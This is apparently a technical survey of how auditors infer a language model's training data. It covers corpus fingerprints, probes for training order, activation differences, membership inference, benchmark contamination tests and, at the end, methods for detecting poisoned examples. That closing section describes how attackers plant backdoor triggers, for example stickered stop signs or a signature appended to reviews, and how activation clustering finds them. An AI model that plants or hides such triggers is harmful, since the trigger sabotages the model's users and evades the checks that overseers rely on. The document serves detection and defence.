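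A small transformer with 160 million parameters learned, through fine-tuning, to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time for C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which had gone through very similar processing, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With five corpora, it was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples from both averaged 63%.

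Further tests on C4 and FineWeb show where the differences are. In some of these tests, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passages before the classifier was trained and tested.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% |
| Text rewritten sentence by sentence, with the format kept | 83.2% |
| Text rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Text rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
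| Original words with line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting matters a lot, but no single feature explains the result. Passages from DCLM-Baseline, another of the corpora, are especially easy to recognise because the program that extracted the text often put a blank line between sentences. An auditor who removes such formatting before probing still has to account for differences in vocabulary and content.

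These numbers also show that a weak text-only baseline can be misleading. Suppose a probe on some model's activations distinguishes C4 from FineWeb 80% of the time. It beats word counts by more than 16 points, which an auditor might take for a training trace. But the small transformer gets 87% without using that model, so a training trace isn't needed to explain the probe's result.

### Fingerprints in text that a model writes

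Mansour and Heckel also examined text written by three models, each trained on only one corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu). Each model wrote 8,192 passages, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched these passages to the right corpus 89.15% of the time, almost as often as it did for original text (89.76%).

To learn about a model's training data, an auditor may do better to classify the model's own writing than to probe its activations on supplied documents. A page from RefinedWeb has RefinedWeb's fingerprint whichever model processes it, but when a model writes a page from one token, nearly all of the fingerprint has to come from the model.

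An auditor can also use this method to estimate roughly what proportion of the training data came from each source. Mansour and Heckel applied it to two models trained on known mixtures, one with four sources and one with seven. They collected 2,048 passages from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The counts approximated the true shares for most sources. For the four-source model, the classifier assigned almost no passages to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which were not in that model's training data. It assigned some to C4, which was also absent, because C4 overlaps with Common Crawl, which the model had trained on.

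That error shows the method's main weakness for claims about provenance. The classifier can only assign text to a corpus on a fixed list, so a model trained on an unlisted corpus will still appear to match a listed one. Mansour and Heckel also point out that two corpora with the same sources in different proportions are hard to distinguish using single passages.

A model can also acquire a fingerprint from another model's outputs. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on answers written by GPT-4o, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. The fine-tuned model had taken on some of GPT-4o's style without access to GPT-4o's training data. A match in style is therefore reason to suspect that a model learned from a corpus or something resembling it, but it cannot show that any particular page was in the training data.

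### A trace of when the model learned something

The cleanest evidence for a training trace in activations comes from an experiment in which the text contains no clue to when the model learned about the person in question. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use what it already knew about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about one group after another, for five epochs each. They then asked the model a kind of question it had not trained on, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations before it answered. In each experiment, these questions differed only in the alias.

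The researchers averaged the activations for each of the six groups to get six centroids. They then built an axis from the difference between the first and last groups' centroids, averaged over several runs and prompts. When they projected the centroids onto this axis, all six fell in the order of training, almost on a straight line.

An axis built from the first and last groups will tend to separate those two, but its construction does not determine the order of the four groups in between. Two of the four runs in the main comparison were also not used to build the axis. If the order in either of those runs were random, the chance of all six groups being in the right place would be 1 in 720. The lines for the four runs were roughly parallel, even though each run used different aliases.

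The researchers then trained linear probes on 80% of the aliases from two groups and tested them on the remaining 20%. The model had trained on all of these aliases, but the test aliases were new to the probes. The probes distinguished the first group from the last more than 90% of the time. Groups from neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially if both came early in training.

Probes scored 50%, which is chance, in all three controls:

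- with shuffled labels;
- on the original Llama model, before any fine-tuning;
- on a model fine-tuned on all six groups mixed together from the start.

The original Llama model also serves as a demanding text-only check, because a probe on a capable model's activations could have used any clue to the groups in the aliases or questions. The mixed model is a stricter control because it was trained on the same text about the same people, with only the order changed.

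Clustering would probably have missed this signal. The early and late groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components of the activations, and the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance.

The trace was also hard to remove. The researchers trained the six-stage model for another 30 epochs on all the groups mixed together, so the training no longer distinguished between them. The probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, with most of the loss in the first few epochs. One explanation they offer is that training does not push a model to remove harmless distinctions.

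### What the trace measures

To find out what the axis represents, the researchers added a seventh stage in which they trained again on one of the earlier groups. That group's centroid moved to the most recent end, so the axis does not record when the model first learned about a group. In another run, training on one group for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved its centroid further toward the recent end. An auditor who finds a group at that end therefore can't tell whether the model trained on it recently or many times. Simple recency also doesn't explain the mixed-training result, because the model had trained on all six groups equally recently and still kept them in order.

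Another possible explanation is that the model is more confident about what it learned last. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a short online post written in response to the result, describes a quick test on the same Llama model. In most of the later layers, a linear map from a token's activation could predict the score the model had given that token beforehand, with an R² above 0.6. If the model has a lower loss on recent training data, a probe for training order may be detecting how well the model predicted the text.

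*Fresh in Memory* tests this kind of explanation. The researchers selected examples so that the early and late groups matched on seven measures of the model's output, such as the entropy of its predictions. They also trained probes on random selections of the same size, to allow for the loss of data. Matching lowered accuracy more than random selection did at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on how well the model had predicted the preceding tokens, which is close to the quantity in the post, had almost no effect at most positions. When they matched on the variety and certainty of the text the model went on to write, accuracy fell by several points at most positions but stayed well above chance. Confidence seems to explain part of the effect, although the researchers could match only on the measures they thought of.

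The aliases in this experiment were random, so only training could have made the model more confident about some than others. Even if confidence explained the whole trace, the trace would still come from training. On ordinary documents, confidence also depends on the text. Legislation is full of stock phrases, so a model may predict a new law confidently without having trained on it. An auditor who used a confidence-based probe on real groups would then mistake predictable writing for training data.

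The activations held a lasting record of when the model had learned about a person, but the trace was much weaker for individual training examples. In a separate two-stage experiment, every person appeared in both stages but with different questions. Probes identified the stage containing a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared completely after mixed training.

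### Staged fine-tuning and ordinary pretraining

The main finding held for Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A version with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning gave about 85% accuracy. The finding also held when the model trained on each example only once, with more examples per person. But all of these experiments fine-tuned an existing model on one group at a time.

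In ordinary pretraining, developers usually shuffle documents from many sources, so legislation and subtitles are spread throughout training. That is closer to the mixed control, in which probes performed at chance. A probe for training order is more likely to be useful when a developer trained in stages, for example by adding legal text at the end.

A shuffled pretraining run leaves some trace of its order, at least in the model's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by correlating the order of the original model's training data with the likelihood that the second model gives each example. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. The developers had assigned the order at random by shuffling the data,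 so it could not depend on the content of the text.

*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) explains why the test works. A model predicts a text better just after training on it, then gradually loses most of that improvement as training continues. The improvement has had less time to fade for texts seen late in training. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured this fading directly with 32 small GPT-2 models. They inserted a 194-token passage into a single training step of some models and compared them with models trained without it. When the passage was ordinary prose, the models trained on it predicted it about 0.04 nats better than the others fifty steps later, and this advantage then decayed.

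However, documents seen later in training do not always leave a much stronger trace. In Banaei and colleagues' run, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell steadily to zero. Documents inserted near the start had an average effect of 0.084 nats per token at the next checkpoint, but only 21% of that remained at the end of the run. For documents inserted near the end, the effect was 0.022 and 82% remained. Both final effects are about 0.018, so a document's effect on the final model depended little on when it was inserted. The final effect still rose slightly with insertion time, which is compatible with the correlation test, because that test can detect a tiny difference by combining very many examples.

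None of these pretraining studies looked for the order in activations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger suspect that their axis already existed in the pretrained Llama model, because separate fine-tuning runs produced nearly parallel lines. If they are right, fine-tuning a model in known stages might reveal an axis that also orders its pretraining data, but none of these studies tested that.

### Subtracting the base model

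When a developer fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result, the auditor has a natural comparison model, because the original is available too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the pair to find out what the fine-tuning was about without access to the fine-tuning data. They ran 10,000 random web texts through both models and, at each of the first five tokens, computed

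δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base),

where h is the activation vector in the middle layer. They then averaged δ over all the texts. Both models processed the same texts, so what remained came from the difference in their parameters. The texts also had nothing to do with the fine-tuning data, so they could not give the subject away.

The researchers interpreted the average difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's activations on a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model then favoured. For one model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary". Second, they added the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about methods of baking cakes.

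The method was tested on 33 models fine-tuned on documents containing false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game, or lists of numbers that made a model express a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the altered answers and tried to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, using up to five prompts to the models. It identified the broad subject, or an equivalent part of the objective, in 91% of cases, and in 82% when it couldn't prompt the models. An agent without the activation differences succeeded in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

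This works because narrow fine-tuning affects how a model processes all text. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward cakes on every input. To check this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two of them, so in those two the shift was a form of overfitting.

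Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The researchers added different amounts of web text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples. Adding one web text for every ten examples weakened the trace considerably. With as many web texts as fine-tuning examples, the agent no longer identified the subject reliably for any of the models. In one Llama model, the smallest addition almost eliminated the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

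The researchers found little or no trace in chat models, which developers fine-tune on a wide range of conversations. A few thousand laws within a broad pretraining mixture would probably leave even less of a trace. The method suits an auditor who suspects that somebody fine-tuned a known model on one narrow subject. If it finds nothing, the subject may still have been one of many in the training data.

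### What each result permits

An auditor can run the least demanding controls first and stop when one explains the probe's success. The table gives the strongest conclusion each result supports.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The probe beats chance with shuffled labels | None, until the auditor has corrected the procedure |
| A text-only classifier does as well as the probe | The text gives the group away |
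| An untrained network does as well as the model | The words give the group away, and the model needs no training to pass them on |
| A comparable model that did not train on the group does as well | The model recognises this kind of text, but could have learned to do so from other text |
| The model does better than the comparable one, but equally well on similar documents written after its training ended | The model probably trained on this kind of text, though not necessarily on these documents |
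| The probe separates inserted documents from matched ones that a coin flip held out | The model trained on the inserted documents |

The last two rows assume that the models and documents are comparable. A newer or larger model may do better because it is more capable, and a difference in format can bias the comparison even if the documents were assigned by coin flip. Failing to find a trace doesn't show that the developer left a document out of training, since a model can train on a document and later lose most of the effect.

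Suppose that, in the dispute over legislation, the probe reaches 92% and a strong text-only classifier reaches 88%. The four-point lead could be a trace of training, so the auditor runs the same probe on a similar model whose published training data contains no legislation. If the probe reaches 91% on that model, three of the four points can be explained without training on legislation, and the probe gives the auditor almost no reason to doubt the developer's denial.

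## Deciding whether a text or benchmark was in the training data

The dispute over legislation concerned a kind of text. A publisher is more likely to ask whether a model trained on a particular page, and a researcher comparing exam scores will want to know whether it trained on the exam itself. These are questions of membership inference, and a probe that only recognises legislation or exam questions can't answer them.

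### Scores from the model's output

The simplest test computes the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss falls below a threshold. The test requires only the probability the model gave to each token. But loss depends much more on how predictable the text is than on whether the model trained on it.

Most other output-based methods try to correct for this. One compares the loss with the text's size after zlib compression, because repetitive text is easy to compress and to predict. Another compares it with the loss on a lowercase copy. The neighbour attack replaces a few words and measures how much the loss rises, since training should have lowered the loss most on a member's exact wording. Reference-based attacks subtract the loss of a second model, ideally a very similar one that did not train on the text.

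Min-K% averages the loss over only the tokens that the model predicted worst. If the model gave the five tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the average loss would be 1.45, but the average over the worst 40% of tokens, the last two, would be 3.11. An ordinary text that is new to the model usually contains a few surprising words. If the model trained on the text, those words should be less surprising.

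### The argument that loss is enough

Activations contain far more numbers than the loss, so one might expect them to reveal more. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that they don't. They treat training as a random process that ends at parameters θ with probability proportional to

exp(−total loss on the training data / T),

where a higher T means more randomness. Adding a text z to the training data adds its loss, ℓ(θ, z), to the total. This multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probability of the finished model with z by its probability without z then gives

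log odds of membership = log prior odds + (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T.

The threshold τ(z) comes from the constant and differs for each text. If models trained on everything except z would all have about the same loss on z, τ(z) is close to that loss. Suppose τ(z) is 2.00, the audited model's loss is 1.95, T is 0.05 and the prior odds are even. The log odds of membership are then 1, so the probability of membership is 0.73.

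The formula depends on the trained model only through its loss on z. If the formula is right, an auditor who knows the loss and the threshold can learn nothing more about membership from activations or gradients.

The argument depends on training behaving like this random draw. Suri, Zhang and Evans dispute this assumption in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024). They analyse training by small gradient steps, which is how developers train models, and conclude that the best possible test for models trained this way needs their parameters. They also built such a test from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

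A more practical objection is that the auditor rarely knows τ(z), because estimating it properly requires training similar models without the text. Activations might help estimate how hard the text is to predict, so an activation-based method could beat a single loss threshold even if Sablayrolles and colleagues are right.

### Reading membership from activations

Auditors usually lack texts that they know were in a model's training data, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, created some. They gathered 100 or 200 texts that the model could not have trained on, because the texts were too recent or ChatGPT had just written them, and fine-tuned the model on a random half. They ran both halves through this fine-tuned proxy, recorded the last token's activations at one layer, and trained a linear probe to separate the halves. They then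 applied the probe to the original model's activations on the texts they wanted to check.

The probe's training texts were split into members and non-members at random, so it could not learn to separate them by date or style. The test texts were less well matched, because the member Wikipedia pages and arXiv abstracts were older than the non-members. The probe's AUC was 0.66 to 0.70 on Wikipedia and 0.57 to 0.60 on abstracts. Even these modest scores may partly reflect dates, because a model's predictions about recent events are less certain whichever pages it trained on.

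Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, used individual neurons. Their method, NA-PDD, starts from 100 known members and 100 known non-members. It counts a neuron as active on a text if the neuron's output exceeds 1. A neuron that is active on members more than 1.5 times as often as on non-members is a member neuron, and non-member neurons meet the opposite condition. The score of a new text is

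(share of member neurons it activates) / (share of non-member neurons it activates),

with both shares averaged over ten layers. A text that activates 30% of the member neurons and 20% of the non-member neurons scores 1.5.

In their main test, Tang and colleagues used news articles from August 2017 as members. To keep the dates the same, they made non-members by altering other articles from that month. They translated the articles into French and back, replaced 15% of the words with another model's guesses, or had a model rewrite the text. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.997. However, only the non-members were machine-edited, so the neurons may have responded to signs of that editing. On arXiv abstracts, where people wrote both groups, the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.59.

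In *Was My Data Used for Training?*, Tan, Luan and colleagues chose their texts more carefully. They collected Wikipedia pages, news stories and arXiv papers published after the models' training ended, fine-tuned each model on some of them (the members) for three or four epochs, and used a random selection of the rest as non-members. Their method, NART, cuts each text into pieces of 128 tokens and records the activations of each piece's last token at every layer. A small network then learns to map these activations to points so that two members lie closer together than a member and a non-member. Each new piece gets the label of the nearest labelled example, and the whole text gets the label that most of its pieces received.

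The AUC was between 0.965 and 0.999 in seven models. Classifiers that used only the text scored between 0.49 and 0.53, so the result can't come from differences in date or vocabulary that those classifiers could detect. A plain loss threshold also did no better than guessing. But none of the compared methods subtracted the loss of the original model before fine-tuning, which was available and nearly ideal as a reference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that activations carry more information than a loss corrected this way.

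On one Llama model, activations from the first layer alone gave an AUC of 0.993 for Wikipedia pages and 0.507, close to chance, for news. It is surprising that a single layer would show such a clear trace of particular Wikipedia pages but none for news. Other researchers need to replicate the result before an auditor relies on it.

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights to infer whether a text was in the training data. At each layer, every attention head produces a table of weights for how much each token draws on each earlier one. The method measures how much these tables change from one layer to the next. It also measures how much they change when the text is edited by dropping tokens, replacing them or adding an unrelated passage at the start. A small neural network, trained on texts known to be in or out of the training data, learns which changes are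 associated with membership.

The paper's explanation is less clear than its scores. It predicts in one place that edits should shift attention more for members, because they turn a familiar text into an unfamiliar one, and in another that they should shift it less. A classifier trained on labelled examples can succeed whichever prediction is true, so its success doesn't confirm either account.

*Neural Breadcrumbs*, by Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model might take a more direct route through its layers on text it has memorised. For a Pythia model with 16 layers, the method computes 2,085 numbers for each text, including the distance between a token's activations at neighbouring layers, the spread of attention, and the confidence of the predictions. A random forest, a large set of decision trees, learns from these numbers to classify texts as training data or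 not. The middle layers were the most informative. The researchers had expected steadier confidence on training texts, but it varied more on those than on other texts.

| Method | Members | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Older Wikipedia pages and arXiv abstracts | Newer ones | 0.57–0.70 |
| Tang and colleagues | News articles | Machine-altered articles from the same month | 0.92–0.997 |
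| Tan and colleagues | Texts used in fine-tuning | Random texts left out | 0.965–0.999 |
| Zaree and colleagues | Older Wikipedia pages | Newer ones | 0.98–0.997 on 32-token extracts |
| Zaree and colleagues | Training part of the Pile | Held-out part of the Pile | 0.83–0.87 on average |
| Makhija and colleagues | Wikipedia pages, books and the training part of the Pile | Wikipedia pages, books and the held-out part of the Pile | 0.85 on average |

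### Classifiers that never used the model

WikiMIA, the Wikipedia benchmark behind several of these results, takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. A reader with no access to the model could sort many of the pages by the events they mention. Das and colleagues tested several published benchmarks of this kind in 2024 and, according to Banaei and colleagues, found that classifiers that never used the model did better than the best attacks that did. One of these classifiers identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, which Tan and colleagues cite as a sign of a flawed benchmark.

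The same year, Duan and colleagues released MIMIR, a benchmark that draws members from the training part of the Pile and non-members from the held-out part. Attacks that had looked promising barely beat guessing on it. Makhija and colleagues ran nine earlier methods on its Wikipedia texts and got AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56.

Activations carry information about era, register and source, so a classifier trained on old pages labelled "member" and new pages labelled "non-member" can learn to date the pages. A loss threshold is less prone to this because it can't learn from the labels which differences to exploit. If activation-based methods score higher than output-based ones on WikiMIA, the reason could just be that activations are a better guide to a page's date.

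The MIMIR results are harder to dismiss. On its Wikipedia texts, Makhija and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 in all but the smallest model, where the earlier methods were near chance. But all the earlier methods also used the model, so this comparison doesn't show how well the text alone separates members from non-members. MIMIR also removes non-members that overlap heavily with the training data, without selecting members to match, which can make the remaining non-members slightly unusual. On GitHub code, tightening the overlap limit from 80% to 20% raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.81 in the smallest model. The researchers attribute the rise to a clearer boundary between seen and unseen text, but the tighter limit may also select unusual code.

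Tan and colleagues also tested their method on ordinary pretraining data, where it reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 on the Pile and 0.94 to 0.99 on DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of web pages. They did not repeat the text-only check on these sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method detected only about 20% of the Pile texts that were in the training data.

### A benchmark with matched texts

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to remove such differences. The benchmark uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is all public, and covers nine domains from three stages of training. In each domain, the researchers chose the non-members first, from the same source as the training data. They searched the full training corpus for every 13-token sequence in each candidate, and rejected the candidate if 20% or more of its sequences appeared there.

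They then looked for members that matched the non-members. If the developer had filtered a source by quality score, they took members from just above the cut-off and non-members from just below it. A search program chose the members so that both groups had similar vocabulary and, where dates were available, the same average date and spread of dates. Both groups also had the same number of texts and nearly the same number of tokens.

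To check the match, the researchers trained a classifier on word counts alone. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain and averaged 0.50. They then tested 18 membership-inference methods on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The zlib comparison, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. The best method trained on labelled examples equalled it but fell to 0.61 on domains absent from its training examples.

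Results differ greatly between kinds of text, which the overall average doesn't show. The table gives the average AUC for each domain, across the eight methods that scored at least 0.60 overall. A range means the domain has two or more parts.

| Domain | AUC with the model | AUC from word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics from the web | 0.57 | 0.52 |
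| Program code | 0.59–0.64 | 0.50 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Stack Exchange questions | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Instructions and conversations | 0.59–0.62 | 0.51 |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics problems with worked solutions | 0.74–0.90 | 0.51 |

Only the purpose-made mathematics datasets are easy to detect. Repetition doesn't explain this, because the web pages appeared nine times on average, while one of the two sets with worked solutions appeared only 1.25 times. Without the mathematics datasets, the average falls to 0.59.

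Shi and colleagues also made a mismatched version, with the same non-members but with members drawn at random from the training data. This changed the AUC of individual methods by as much as 0.42. On mathematics from the web, it raised the AUC of the plain loss threshold by 0.29 and lowered the AUC of the zlib comparison by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct a score from a mismatched benchmark by subtracting a fixed amount.

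None of the 18 methods reads the model's activations. The researchers assumed that the auditor could see the model's output probabilities but not its parameters or gradients, although a few methods also fine-tune the model. The best score, 0.68, is therefore not evidence against activation-based methods. OLMo 2's parameters are public, so anyone could run activation-based methods on the same texts.

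### How much one exposure reveals

The coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2 by Banaei and colleagues, described earlier, is an even fairer test, because the two documents in each pair were also equally hard for the model to predict before training. On documents the model trained on once, a plain loss threshold had an AUC of only 0.519, and the best method without a reference model reached 0.566. Shi and colleagues did not match their texts on difficulty, which may explain some of their higher scores.

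A reference model helps a great deal, as the formula with τ(z) suggests. Subtracting the loss of a similar model trained without the document gives an estimate of how far the audited model's loss lies below the threshold. The table shows how the result depends on the reference.

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.519 |
| Published checkpoint from before this stage of training | 0.603 |
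| Same training data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Same training data and order, except for the inserted documents | 0.767 |

Even the last reference, which no real auditor would have, does not reliably identify individual documents. With one threshold for all sources, it detected 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one document in 500 is a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that threshold are non-members.

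With a separate threshold for each source, the method caught 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. The share of arXiv papers caught rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated exposure rest on only about 100 pairs each. After further training to make the model follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained, so the method may still work on a finished chat model.

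Combining the reference comparison with Min-K% raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816, which bears on the argument that loss is enough. The pattern of losses across tokens therefore held information that the average loss and a single reference did not capture. This could mean that the theory's assumptions fail, or only that one reference model gives a poor estimate of the threshold. All the scores in the study came from token probabilities, so it did not test whether activations would add more.

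If Tan and colleagues' scores on pretraining data are right, internal representations can reveal much more than loss about whether a text was in the training data. Their method had an AUC above 0.9 without any reference model, on text that the models had mostly trained on only once. Banaei and colleagues scored much lower with a nearly perfect reference model. The models and texts differ, but the gap is so large that it is more likely to come from unmatched texts than from a trace of training that loss almost entirely misses. Running NART on the coin-flip pairs would help show which explanation is right.

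### What counts as a member

The yes-or-no definition of membership used so far is hard to apply when texts share passages. Laws quote earlier laws, news sites reprint agency stories, and programmers copy code. If the training data contains a copy of a page with one sentence changed, it is unclear whether the original page counts as a member.

The usual answer is a rule about overlap. The one in *OLMO-DETECT* computes

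overlap = (13-token sequences of the text found in the corpus) / (all its 13-token sequences).

A page of 300 tokens contains 288 sequences of 13 tokens. If the page shares one standard clause of 60 tokens with the training data, 48 of those sequences match, an overlap of 17%, and the page can still count as a non-member. With a shared clause of 80 tokens, the overlap is 24%, and Shi and colleagues would reject the page. No candidate met the rule for two sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, so they had to leave both out.

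The rule counts only exact matches. A copy with every tenth word changed shares no 13-token sequence with the original, but a model trained on it would learn nearly all the same content. Banaei and colleagues instead looked for shared passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 documents, though they acknowledge that shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may remain.

Researchers disagree about whether a rewritten version of a training text should count as a member. Tang and colleagues count a machine-rewritten news article as a non-member, although the original may well have been in the training data. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite both members and non-members, and counted it as a success that their method still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.997. Makhija and colleagues tested their classifier on copies of members with about 15% of the words replaced. It recognised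 only 13% to 27% of them, which is a good result if the auditor cares about wording rather than content.

An auditor has to decide what counts as a copy before choosing non-members. Exact wording may matter most for a copyright claim, while a reworded exam question with the same answer can be just as damaging as an exact copy. A score from a benchmark that uses one definition may not apply under the other.

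### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from single documents to test whether a model trained on a collection, such as one publisher's archive. Maini and colleagues proposed a version for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). The owner supplies the suspect documents and a comparable set that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts. The auditor computes several membership scores for every document and uses half of the documents to learn how to combine the scores. On the other half, the auditor runs a statistical test of whether the suspect documents score higher on average than the comparison documents by more than chance would explain.

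The coin-flip pairs show how quickly this evidence accumulates. Within a pair, the score of the inserted document exceeded that of its partner by 0.0221 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The average difference is therefore d = 0.71 standard deviations. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection is about

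n = (2.49 / d)².

An auditor needs 13 pairs when d = 0.71, 14 with the different-order reference, and 87 with the published checkpoint, where d is only 0.27. Comparing the average scores of 20 members and 20 non-members raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990.

The same test would work on scores from a probe, but either way it requires matched non-members. If the suspect papers score higher for any reason other than being in the training data, such as their file format or the model's training on similar papers, a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

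### Benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if some or all of it was in the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) tests for this without needing texts known to be outside the training data. It compares how well a model predicts the benchmark's examples in their published order and in many random orders. If the published order carries no meaning, a model that never trained on the file has only a 1 in 100 chance of predicting that order better than all of 99 random ones, so such a result is evidence of contamination. The test can miss contamination if the developer shuffled the examples before training, or if the file appeared only once or twice in the training data.

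Liu and colleagues tried to detect contamination from activations, using a model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The training data included PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, once and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, twice. The proxy-model probe had an AUC of 0.54 on PubMedQA and 0.52 on CommonsenseQA. The other methods scored between 0.46 and 0.53.

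Those scores are almost useless for judging a single question, but how much they reveal about a whole benchmark depends on the number of questions. With roughly 800 test questions in each group, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.014 when the true value is 0.5. An AUC of 0.52 could therefore easily occur by chance, but 0.54 rarely would. This makes the PubMedQA result weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, provided the two groups of questions were otherwise alike.

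The results are much stronger for GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems. OLMo 2's developer deliberately included some GSM8K problems in training. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the zlib comparison separated those problems from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.99, while word counts alone gave 0.52 for the domain. In the largest OLMo 3 model, the AUC rounded to 1.00. For this benchmark and these models, an auditor can detect training on a single problem from output probabilities, without activations.

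Those results depended on held-out problems from the same dataset. Most auditors of a public benchmark don't have such problems, and newly written ones may differ in style or difficulty. Exam writers can make later audits possible by writing more questions than they need and keeping a random half private. If the public half later gets higher familiarity scores from a model, and the two halves have the same format, the difference is probably due to either chance or training on the public half.

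## Finding poisoned examples

Suppose the auditor now works for the developer and has the training data, but suspects that somebody has planted examples in it. Attackers often poison data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as the odd string in the footer of the page about plant imports. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally on all other inputs. Most detectors look for the poisoned examples, so they need the suspect training data as well as the model's parameters.

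### The same answer for a different reason

The idea of looking for poisoned examples in activations comes from work on classifiers. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that reads street signs. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The trained network then classifies both real speed limit signs and stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. The activations for the two groups should differ even though the output is the same, because the network relies on features of speed limit signs for the first group and on features of a stop sign together with the sticker for the second.

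*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives a reason why training should widen the difference between poisoned and clean examples. The trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training tends to produce parameters that amplify it. Their detector failed on the raw images but worked on the activations.

These detectors may often be detecting wrong labels rather than a trace of training. Chen and colleagues found that the activations of poisoned images lay close to those of ordinary images from their original class. A network trained only on correctly labelled signs would probably also separate stop signs from speed limit signs, with or without a sticker. Detecting wrong labels is still useful to someone cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a backdoor.

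### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Split the examples by label.
4. Within each label, reduce the activations to about 10 numbers per example.
5. Run k-means with two clusters.

Since k-means always returns two clusters, the auditor still has to judge the result. The quickest way is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and the most uneven clean split was 70/30. Classes with 15% poisoned examples split about 85/15. But a class with 30% poisoned examples split 71/29, almost the same as the most uneven clean class.

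A slower but more reliable test is to remove one cluster, train a new network without it, and have the new network classify the removed examples. The score is

(removed examples that get their own label) / (removed examples that get the most common other label).

If a model retrained without a cluster of images labeled "speed limit" classifies 20 of them as speed limits and 450 as stop signs, the cluster's score is 20/450, or about 0.04. Chen and colleagues treat a cluster that scores below 1 as poisoned. In their tests, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

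In the original experiments on handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. In the experiments on film reviews, the attacker added a signature to the end of positive reviews and labelled them "negative". These reviews made up 10% of the negative class, and the method found all of them. The smaller cluster was easy to recognise because its typical words were "good", "fun" and the signature.

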